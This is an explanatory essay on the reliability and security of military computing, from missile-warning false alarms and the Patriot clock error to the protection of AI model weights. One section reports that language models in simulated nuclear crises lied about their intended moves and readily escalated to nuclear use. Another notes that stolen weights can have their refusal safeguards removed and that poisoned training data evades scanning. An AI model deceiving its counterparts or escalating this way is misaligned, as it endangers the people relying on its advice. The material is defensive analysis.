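A warning system can easily use a standby computer because it needs little of its past data. If the standby takes over with positions that are a few seconds old, the next radar sweep corrects them. A simulation cannot recover lost steps from an outside source, so it relies on checkpoints. Keeping a second Frontier idle as a standby would double the hardware cost and recover at most the 4.3 per cent of time taken up by failures and checkpoints.

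A standby is also useful only while it is ready. Suppose technicians take SAGE's second computer out of service for planned tests a tenth of the time (again an invented figure). The centre would then depend on one machine for 876 hours a year. At 95 per cent availability, that would add about 44 hours of downtime, twice the 22 hours caused by both computers breaking down together. To avoid this, the technicians would need to be able to stop a test and return the standby to service within minutes.

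## False warnings and wrong answers

A standby computer protects a warning centre against breakdowns, but it doesn't help when every machine is correctly processing the wrong data. That happened on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, whose computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado process missile warnings for the United States and Canada.

### Two American false warnings

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traces the alarm to a test. NORAD was replacing its computers with a system of 84 machines and more than ten million instructions, over a hundred times as many as SAGE's main program. NORAD had no separate place to test the new software, so staff tested it on the live system. On 9 November they accidentally fed a practice scenario into the live missile-warning computers, and the screens showed a mass attack.

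Officers doubted the attack because the screens were the only evidence of it. They checked with the radar sites and looked at the raw satellite data, and found no missiles. The checks took about six minutes, during which fighters took off and the nuclear forces went on alert.

NORAD continually sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message looked like an attack warning with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component in a communications computer began writing other digits in those spaces, so the command posts received warnings of a mass attack. It happened again three days later, during testing.

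Bomber crews started their engines on 3 June. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command posts, and NORAD had detected no launch. In 1985 testimony, GAO said that the faulty chip cost 46 cents and that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in these incidents.

NORAD built a separate test site for $16 million and stopped using blank attack warnings to check its communication lines. It also gave its own command post a display of the messages it was sending to other command posts, which suggests that staff could not easily see those messages before.

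These changes dealt with the two faults, but false alarms also had other causes. In October 1979 a radar had registered an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. GAO accepted that such errors could recur, because no system can cover every exception. The summary of GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, confirms that false events had not stopped.

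A 1986 GAO report, as summarised by the IT Law Wiki, found that NORAD and three other command centres still did not process and display warning data identically. In June 1980 a mismatch between screens had helped expose the error, but officers would learn less from a mismatch if they were used to seeing them.

### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer at the control centre near Moscow was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. It was a tense month. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and Soviet intelligence was using a computer model called RYaN to help look for signs of a surprise attack.

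Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust such a new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. However, real missiles would not have come into the radars' view for several more minutes. Investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software classified as rocket flames.

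Most of this comes from interviews that Petrov and his former commander gave from the 1990s onwards. Petrov said he had been only about half sure. He could not have launched missiles himself, but his report shaped what the generals heard first. His best argument, that five missiles were too few, came from his idea of how a war would begin, not from a sensor. That argument would not have helped if his screen had shown hundreds of missiles, as the American screens did in 1979.

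### Why most warnings are false

Even a very good sensor will produce mostly false warnings if attacks are rare enough. Suppose (all these figures are assumptions) that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives one false warning a year. Then on any day

chance of a true warning = 0.00001 × 0.99 = 0.0000099
chance of a false warning = 1 ÷ 365 = 0.00274

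and the share of warnings that are true is

0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.00274) = 0.0036,

or about 0.4 per cent. Only one warning in about 280 is real. The result is easy to get wrong because "99 per cent" sounds like the chance that a warning is true. It is actually the chance of a warning if there is an attack, whereas an officer looking at a screen needs to know the chance of an attack if there is a warning.

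A second sensor helps a great deal. Suppose it performs as well as the first, that its errors are independent, and that officers believe a warning only if both sensors give one on the same day. The chance of a true double warning is 0.00001 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0000098. The chance of a false one is 1/365 × 1/365 = 0.0000075. The share that are true is now

0.0000098 ÷ (0.0000098 + 0.0000075) = 0.57,

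or 57 per cent. False double warnings come only once in 365 years, and the price is that the pair misses 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent.

This gain depends on the errors being independent. A common-mode failure can remove nearly all of it:

| Share of false warnings that affect both sensors | Chance that a double warning is real |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
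| All | 0.4% |

The American false warnings of 1979 and June 1980 arose in the computers that combined or passed on sensor reports, so more radars would not have prevented them. Officers got an independent check only by bypassing those computers and contacting the sensor sites.

The chance that a warning is right also depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per day in a crisis, a single warning is right 27 per cent of the time, and two independent warnings that agree are right 99 per cent of the time. Governments can therefore reasonably take a warning more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear war, and a government that overestimates it will treat a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds as strong evidence of an attack.

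### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have intercepted it did not fire, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes to a rounding error.

When a Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses its speed to predict where it will be a moment later, and then looks only in that part of the sky. If the object is there, the computer treats it as a Scud and goes on tracking it. The prediction needs an accurate time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095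 seconds. After 100 hours,

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks
3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculates that this moved the search area by 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of 2,000 metres a second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. Whichever speed is right, the timing error was five times the amount that makes the system lose its target, and that amount builds up in about 20 hours.

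On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Since the error grows steadily and the system fails at 50 per cent, the Army could have calculated the limit of 20 hours from these data, but nobody did. The Army wrote a correction and, on 21 February, warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took at most 90 seconds.

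The battery had run for 100 hours without a break, so its availability was very good. The Patriot's designers had expected a battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders for fear that they might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, which is how the error was discovered.

### Could anyone trust missile-defence software?

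Six years before Dhahran, computer scientists argued about a far more ambitious system. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. David Parnas, who had long worked on military software, joined a panel advising on its computers, which paid him $1,000 a day, as he recalls in *SDI* (1988). He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. According to Wordyard (2007), he said he had no political judgement to offer and objected only as an engineer.

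His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large programs contain serious errors when people first use them.
2. Engineers find these errors mainly by running the program in realistic conditions and correcting it.
3. Nobody could create realistic conditions for SDI without a nuclear attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct anything.
4. So nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the software.

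Parnas only needed to show that nobody could know beforehand that the system would work. An engineer who tests a bridge with a ten-tonne lorry and a thirty-tonne lorry can be fairly confident that it will hold a twenty-tonne one. Testing software doesn't give the same confidence, because one changed bit can send a program down a path that no test has covered.

McCarthy (1985), a founder of artificial intelligence research, complained in a letter that the critics were speaking beyond their competence. In a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science makes even the most complex programs impossible to verify. He was right about that, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes the missiles and decoys the enemy will use. The Patriot's software could have passed such a proof if its specification had assumed,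 as the designers did, that the system would run for only a few hours at a time.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, gave a better reply in its December 1985 report. It agreed that a tightly centralised system would be too complex to trust, and criticised the contractors for designing one. It proposed battle stations that would mostly work on their own and exchange little information, so that engineers could test a few and draw conclusions about the whole. Danny Cohen, the panel's chair, defended this position in a debate at MIT against Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum. Bowyer (2002) built a university course module around the debate.

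Parnas answered that the stations could not be so independent. They would need one another's tracking data to tell warheads from decoys, and they would share the same design errors. The six Patriot batteries that protected Dhahran's airfields and ports support his point about design errors. Each had its own computer, so a broken chip in one would not have stopped the others. But any battery running the uncorrected software for 100 hours would have had the same clock error. Decentralising a system limits the damage from breakdowns much better than the damage from mistakes in a shared program.

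The Patriot also gives the Eastport group some support. Because it was a small system in repeated use, the Army could learn from each Scud attack, and it changed the software six times during the conflict. A defence against thousands of Soviet missiles would have had no earlier, smaller wars to learn from. It would have depended on simulations, and GAO later reviewed critical defence software and found that testing was often flawed, with inaccurate models and no trial of the whole system together. The United States never built the space-based system, so the question was never settled. Parnas seems to have had the stronger argument about any system that must work perfectly the first time, but the Eastport group did not think SDI had to do that.

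### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets faults combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. The June 1980 alarm is a good example of complexity. The test messages were a safety measure, but they supplied the blank warnings that the faulty chip filled in.

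The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of dangerous incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In one, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. The alarm was wrongly wired at another base, in Wisconsin, where it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In another incident, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. In 1979 NORAD again mistook test data for an attack.

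The obvious reply is that none of these errors led to war. This is real evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose that there have been twenty false warnings serious enough to matter (nobody has an agreed count). If each had a 14 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all twenty would be

0.86²⁰ = 0.05,

or one in twenty. The record therefore makes a risk much above 14 per cent per warning unlikely, but a risk of 5 per cent would be quite compatible with it and still alarming. Perrow's theory has the opposite weakness. An accident confirms it, and a long period without one can always count as luck, so it is hard to say what would refute it.

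These errors did not lead to war because in every case somebody had time to check, and no machine could launch a weapon on its own. The systems were complex but not tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory does not predict that the errors would end in war. Launch on warning tightens the coupling by leaving less time to check. Ruling out an attack in 1979 took six minutes, which is nearly all of the seven that Blair's timetable leaves for a president to decide. The safety record is therefore a poor guide to how safe a system would be without that time.

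### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Several governments and armed forces are trying out language models for analysis and advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have since had successors, behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played the leader of an invented nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

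On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one from a list of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The announcement could be a lie, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that Payne was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception.

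The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model made a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

The rules of the game probably account for some of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would normally have lost territory, so the refusal to concede may show only that the models were playing to win. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them cunning, unpredictable and fond of risk, which may help explain why Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a tool. He answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style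 in either role.

The game's accident rule also had a large effect. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action that an accident escalated. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this result to show how a design choice can produce an accurate but misleading headline. These accidents are also the closest the study comes to a false warning, because the opponent could see the action but not that it was unintended, and had no second sensor to check.

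The most important finding for warning systems is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. In games with no deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a model that is cautious in a test with no deadline might not stay cautious when missiles are fifteen minutes away.

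Other tests had less alarming results. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first two rounds, in which the players set their own aims, both states found ways to avoid war, which surprised the people running the simulation. According to the article, Payne's paper is also more careful than most of the headlines about it.

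*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios, varied by country and wording, to eight models five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

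Part of the gap between the two studies is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, or about 31 choices. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ = 0.47,

or 47 per cent. A tendency that looks negligible in a single question can therefore matter over a long crisis. It does not account for 20 games out of 21, and the scoring and the longer menu of nuclear options probably explain some of the rest.

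The answers were also unstable. All five answers to a prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of escalation cases. In 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Jensen and his colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary, so a stricter setting might give steadier answers, though not necessarily better ones. They have no human answers for comparison, so experts might disagree with one another just as often. Neither study measured whether a model can tell a false warning from a real one, which is what a warning centre would most need to know.

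### When operators trust the machine too much

Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This helps only if those people can disagree with the machine. In 1999 the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without advice from a computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be accurate. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

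During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had been working largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, when nobody would have time to check each target, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

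People also sometimes disregard correct information from computers. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending. Experience also seems to matter. In a 2024 study of 9,000 people in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn asked participants to identify aircraft with advice that sometimes came from an AI. People who knew only a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

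Real attacks are so rare that, with the figures used above, an officer who dismissed every warning from a single sensor would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack. Practice attacks can keep officers from becoming complacent, but officers may then assume that a real attack is another exercise.

A language model makes this harder because it can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and no sign that the model might answer differently next time. Asking five times takes little effort, and any disagreement would be a useful warning. But matching answers would prove much less, because all five come from the same weights and may share the same mistake. In the escalation tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

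Petrov was able to doubt his computer because he had information that it lacked, such as how new it was and how a war would probably start. An officer working with AI similarly needs to know where the model has failed before, and that raising a doubt will not end their career. Petrov's superiors praised him at first but then, by his own account, reprimanded him for not filling in his log.

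## Protecting the computer from spying, sabotage and attack

NORAD's false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, but an enemy with access to the same computers could have caused one deliberately, or blanked the screens during a real attack. Security engineers therefore try to protect secrecy, integrity and availability. Secrecy means only authorised people can read the data, and integrity means only authorised people can change the data or the programs. Availability means the computer works when it is needed, which an enemy may try to prevent.

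These aims often conflict. A second copy of a database keeps a command centre working after a fire, but it also gives spies another target. Operators who disconnect a system at the first sign of an intruder protect its secrets but lose the use of it, which may be what the intruder wanted.

Encryptors, the devices that scramble traffic between two buildings, show the conflict in numbers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for guarding AI models against the most capable states, call for two encryptors from different makers in a row, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the line works only when both do:

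0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998.

The downtime doubles, from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. In SAGE, by contrast, either of the two computers could do the job, so having a second one reduced the downtime.

The balance between security and availability depends on what the computer is used for. Livermore could stop El Capitan for a week to investigate a suspected leak, but a missile-warning centre could not stop its computer for an hour. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, puts security well ahead of availability at its highest level of protection for AI models. At that level, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, a rule that a missile-warning centre could hardly accept.

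### Two clearances on one machine

Early military computers were fairly easy to guard. Staff kept the machine in a locked room, ran one job at a time, and erased the memory or removed the tapes between jobs. In the 1960s computers began to switch rapidly between many users, whose terminals could be miles away. The data of a user cleared for secrets might then sit in the same memory as the data of a user with no clearance.

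The Pentagon formed a task force on the problem in 1967 under Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force concluded that engineers could build an acceptably safe shared system if every user had clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not one that also served uncleared users over ordinary lines. Pentagon policy at the time prohibited shared systems for classified work. The task force wanted to relax that policy because nobody would learn to secure such systems without running some.

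The task force thought operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every condition. A programmer might leave a hidden entry point, or a user might guess a four-digit access code. One wrong bit in memory could switch off a safeguard, so an ordinary malfunction could also leak information. The task force recommended automatic checks that the safeguards were working, but warned that a safeguard and its check could fail together.

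The government kept *Security Controls for Computer Systems* secret for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979. Ware (2000) credits the document with launching computer security in the Defense Department.

### The reference monitor and two rules

If nobody can test a whole operating system, engineers can try to put all its security decisions into one small part, called a reference monitor. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. Whenever a program tries to open a file, the monitor checks whether the program has permission, then allows or refuses the request and records it.

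A reference monitor has to meet three requirements. It must check every access, since one unguarded route makes guarding the others pointless. It must be impossible for anyone to alter the monitor or its list of permissions. And the monitor must be small enough for people to verify that it works. A team might be able to check a few thousand instructions line by line, but it could not check NORAD's ten million.

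The monitor also needs rules to apply. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the best-known set in 1973, after the Air Force had become worried about shared mainframes (*Data Protection and Security*). Every file and every user gets a level, such as unclassified or secret. *Bell-La Padula Properties*, a university teaching slide, gives the two main rules in short form:

- A user may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than the user's. (No reading up.)
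- A user who is reading one file may write to another only if the second file's level is at least as high as the first's. (No writing down.)

Suppose that a laboratory computer holds a secret file on a warhead and an unclassified canteen menu. Ana has secret clearance and Ben has none. The rules give:

| | Read warhead file | Write to warhead file | Read menu | Write to menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
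| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only while she is not reading the warhead file |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first rule keeps Ben away from the secret. The second restricts Ana, who is trustworthy, because the software she runs may not be. Ben might give her a program for laying out menus that also contains hidden instructions to open the warhead file and paste it into the menu. The program runs with Ana's clearance, so the first rule lets it read the file. The second stops it from writing the contents where Ben could read them, whether or not Ana and the program are careful or honest.

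The table also shows a serious gap in these two rules. They stop Ben from reading the warhead file but let him write to it, so he could fill it with nonsense. They protect the file's secrecy but not its integrity. The full model adds a third rule that gives each file a list of permitted users, which would stop Ben if someone had drawn up the list properly. But a false number in a missile-warning file could do more harm than a stolen one, so a warning centre needs separate rules about who may change what.

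A second gap is that programs can signal to each other without sharing a file. Ana's rogue program could make the computer run slowly for a second to send a 1 and at normal speed to send a 0, and Ben could read the message by timing his own work. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes. A two-terabyte AI model would take about half a million years, so slow leaks are a grave danger mainly to small secrets.

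Finally, the rules work only if the labels are right and people keep quiet. Somebody has to be able to declassify a file, and that person can do it wrongly. No monitor can prevent Ana from memorising a number and telling Ben at lunch. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, Bell (2005) still considered the model's principles sound, but found it difficult to discuss the model apart from the other security work that real systems need.

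### Air gaps and what crosses them

Isolation, the older method, is still the main protection for the most secret machines. An air gap means that a secret system has no connection to outside networks. This prevents most remote attacks without relying on the operating system to keep strangers out.

A supercomputer can be moved from unclassified to classified work, as Los Alamos did with Venado in 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration says the laboratory had planned the move from the start. Moving a machine back is riskier, because secrets may remain in its storage. The Ware task force already worried that nobody fully understood how to erase magnetic media.

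Some data usually still crosses an air gap, because scientists need new software and staff need to send out results. Thiergart and colleagues describe a process in which incoming data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software scans it for malicious content, a person reviews anything suspicious, and only data that passes goes further. Some systems use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. An inward-only link helps protect secrecy because nothing can leave through it, but a corrupted file can still come in and damage the integrity of the system.

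The scan is also weak for AI, because a training example can look harmless to a person and still teach a model to behave badly in particular circumstances. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection cannot reliably catch skilled attackers, so they require the staging area and hope for better research.

Military commanders face a similar problem with data from the field. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, said he would not let a corps commander's "dirty data" onto it (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). The commander may take risks with unchecked data inside his own area, but anything he sends to the wider network has to pass through a security device. This seems a sensible compromise, since it delays data at the boundary rather than where officers are fighting.

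The Pentagon also grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, to put their AI on networks at both levels. It did not say when the models would be available, and some companies had not settled the details. The grades concern data security, so running an AI model on a Level 7 network does not make its answers more accurate.

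Ware's problem may also be returning in a new form. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a planned scientific platform that will run hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and operate in open, restricted and classified environments. The difficult case, which in 1970 was an uncleared person at a distant terminal, could here be an agent whose task needs data from two security levels. Engineers will have to decide what clearance the agent has and what it may carry from one level to the other.

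### Rooms, people and parts

An air gap does not stop a spy from listening through the wall. American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in accredited rooms called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that muffles speech. Windows are normally forbidden, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material lies in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. Computers also give off faint radio signals and disturb the power supply, and a receiver outside could reconstruct data from either. Builders therefore shield the room and filter its electricity. Thiergart and colleagues propose applying most of these measures to AI data centres and banning all wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside.

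People with permission to enter are harder to guard against. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, but disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to a model. Some said a model could not be secure unless that number was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Simple arithmetic explains the appeal of a short list, and of another measure, the two-person rule. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign power (an invented figure). With 100 people, the chance that at least one does is

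1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095,

or 9.5 per cent. Cutting the list to 20 people reduces it to 2 per cent. If instead all 100 keep their access but two must approve every sensitive action, a theft needs two spies, and the chance that there are two is only about 0.5 per cent. On these numbers the two-person rule does more good than dismissing four-fifths of the staff. The catch is that the figures assume spies turn up independently, whereas a foreign service that has recruited one employee can use that employee to find another.

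An enemy can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The Ware task force warned that someone with access during manufacture could hide a listening device that nobody would find because the computer was so complex, and modern chips are far more complex. Buyers can X-ray a sample of parts, test their electrical behaviour and keep lists of approved makers. These checks work well against counterfeits but much less well against a small change to a chip's design, which would appear in every chip and leave no genuine one for comparison. Using two suppliers helps, as with the encryptors, but it is hard to buy half of a supercomputer's processors from a second maker and get the two halves to work well together.

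The task force's scope excluded open physical attack, which is harder to leave out now that drones have hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. The Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan for fiscal 2027 includes "hardened" data centres, accredited as SCIFs and built at several sites simultaneously, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop. The quoted passage does not define "hardened", and SCIF accreditation is mainly about protecting secrets. A bomb outside a windowless, shielded room could still cut off its power or cooling. Spreading the work over several sites probably improves availability more than thicker walls would, though each site that holds a copy of a model is another place from which it could be stolen.

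### Why stolen weights matter more than a stolen machine

A supercomputer is hard to steal because it fills a large room and needs megawatts of power. Its owner would also notice the loss and could order another. An AI model's weights, however, are data, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The owner may never find out, and improving security afterwards does not bring the copy back.

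The copy is also cheap to run. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Tokens are pieces of words, and a thousand of them make about 750 words, so a million words would cost the thief less than $7. A rival that stole the chips instead would still need the training data, the methods and months of work.

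According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), some of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in its weights, where a thief can remove them, and a theft could also erase years of a country's technical lead. An enemy with a copy of a military model, such as one that sorts a warning centre's radar tracks, could secretly test millions of decoys against it and use the ones that worked in an attack.

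It is uncertain how often model weights have been stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft up to December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, but a leak by people who already have the file is different from a break-in. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about most of the advanced state attacks they know of.

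### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
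| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation for weights not in production use; eight layers |

The chances of getting past each layer of security multiply, as the chances of failure do for standby computers. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past each layer, two layers let through one attempt in 4 and eight let through one in 256. This again holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off several layers at once, eight layers may protect no better than one.

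In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels also cover only theft, as RAND deliberately left out integrity and availability. A defence ministry that reached SL5 could therefore still be running an altered model.

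The main advance since then is a draft design that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND, they name all three aims: secrecy, integrity and availability. Their design has an air-gapped network containing further isolated "weight enclaves", which run only software that has passed testing and carries a digital signature.

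The cleverest part of the design is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Take the two-terabyte model again, which is 16 trillion bits. On a fast line of 10 billion bits per second, a thief could copy it in

16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds,

or 27 minutes. If the hardware passes only a million bits per second, the same theft takes 16 million seconds, about 185 days. Yet a million bits per second is enough for roughly 20,000 words of text every second, so many people could still use the model. The limit works even if nobody detects the intruder, and even if the intruder has defeated the other safeguards.

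RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be right, depending on the use. The limit suits an enclave that answers questions in text, but it is a poor fit for training one model across several distant sites, which have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, those sites would have to carry anything above the limit on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. If the Pentagon adopted the rule for its planned data centres, it might have to train each model at a single site.

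The limit also does not protect small secrets, such as methods for improving models, which a person can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. Others may therefore learn how a state makes its models even if it guards the weights perfectly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to these methods and lists 44 ways to obtain them.

Hardware security has improved somewhat. In confidential computing, data stays encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although the technology was not yet ready for production use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection but still depend on a separate processor for it, and that makers of commercial chips do not claim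 their products can resist an attacker with physical access.

Companies' promises are looser than either document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt security measures based on RAND's once its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures are meant to make theft hard for criminals and "eventually" for states. The evaluation gave the developer zero for numerical security thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some other developers have made no public security commitments.

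This matters to the Pentagon because the eight companies' models presumably also exist outside its networks. The copy on a Level 7 network may sit in a shielded room behind armed guards, but a sensible thief would target the least protected copy, which is probably on a company's own servers. The government's rooms protect its questions and secret data very well, but they protect the model only if nobody holds a copy anywhere less secure, or if secret training changes the government's copy so much that the outside copies are no longer a substitute.

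### What the protection costs

Isolation slows repairs. A connected computer can receive a correction within hours of its release, while staff on an isolated network have to bring it in, scan it, test it and sign it. The delay is partly a security problem, since attackers often exploit faults for which a correction already exists. Isolation makes such faults harder to reach, but an insider can still exploit them. Late corrections also reduce accuracy. The correction for the Patriot's clock arrived a day after the attack at Dhahran, and each extra check at a boundary would have delayed it further.

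Secrecy also means fewer reviewers. Outside scientists regularly find errors in open software and published models because so many of them look. Only people with clearance and a reason to be there can check work behind an air gap. The draft standard requires at least two authorised people to be present in the protected area at all times, so even a check that needs only one engineer occupies a second person. Private companies also can't investigate their staff as governments can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any company could vet people well enough without government help.

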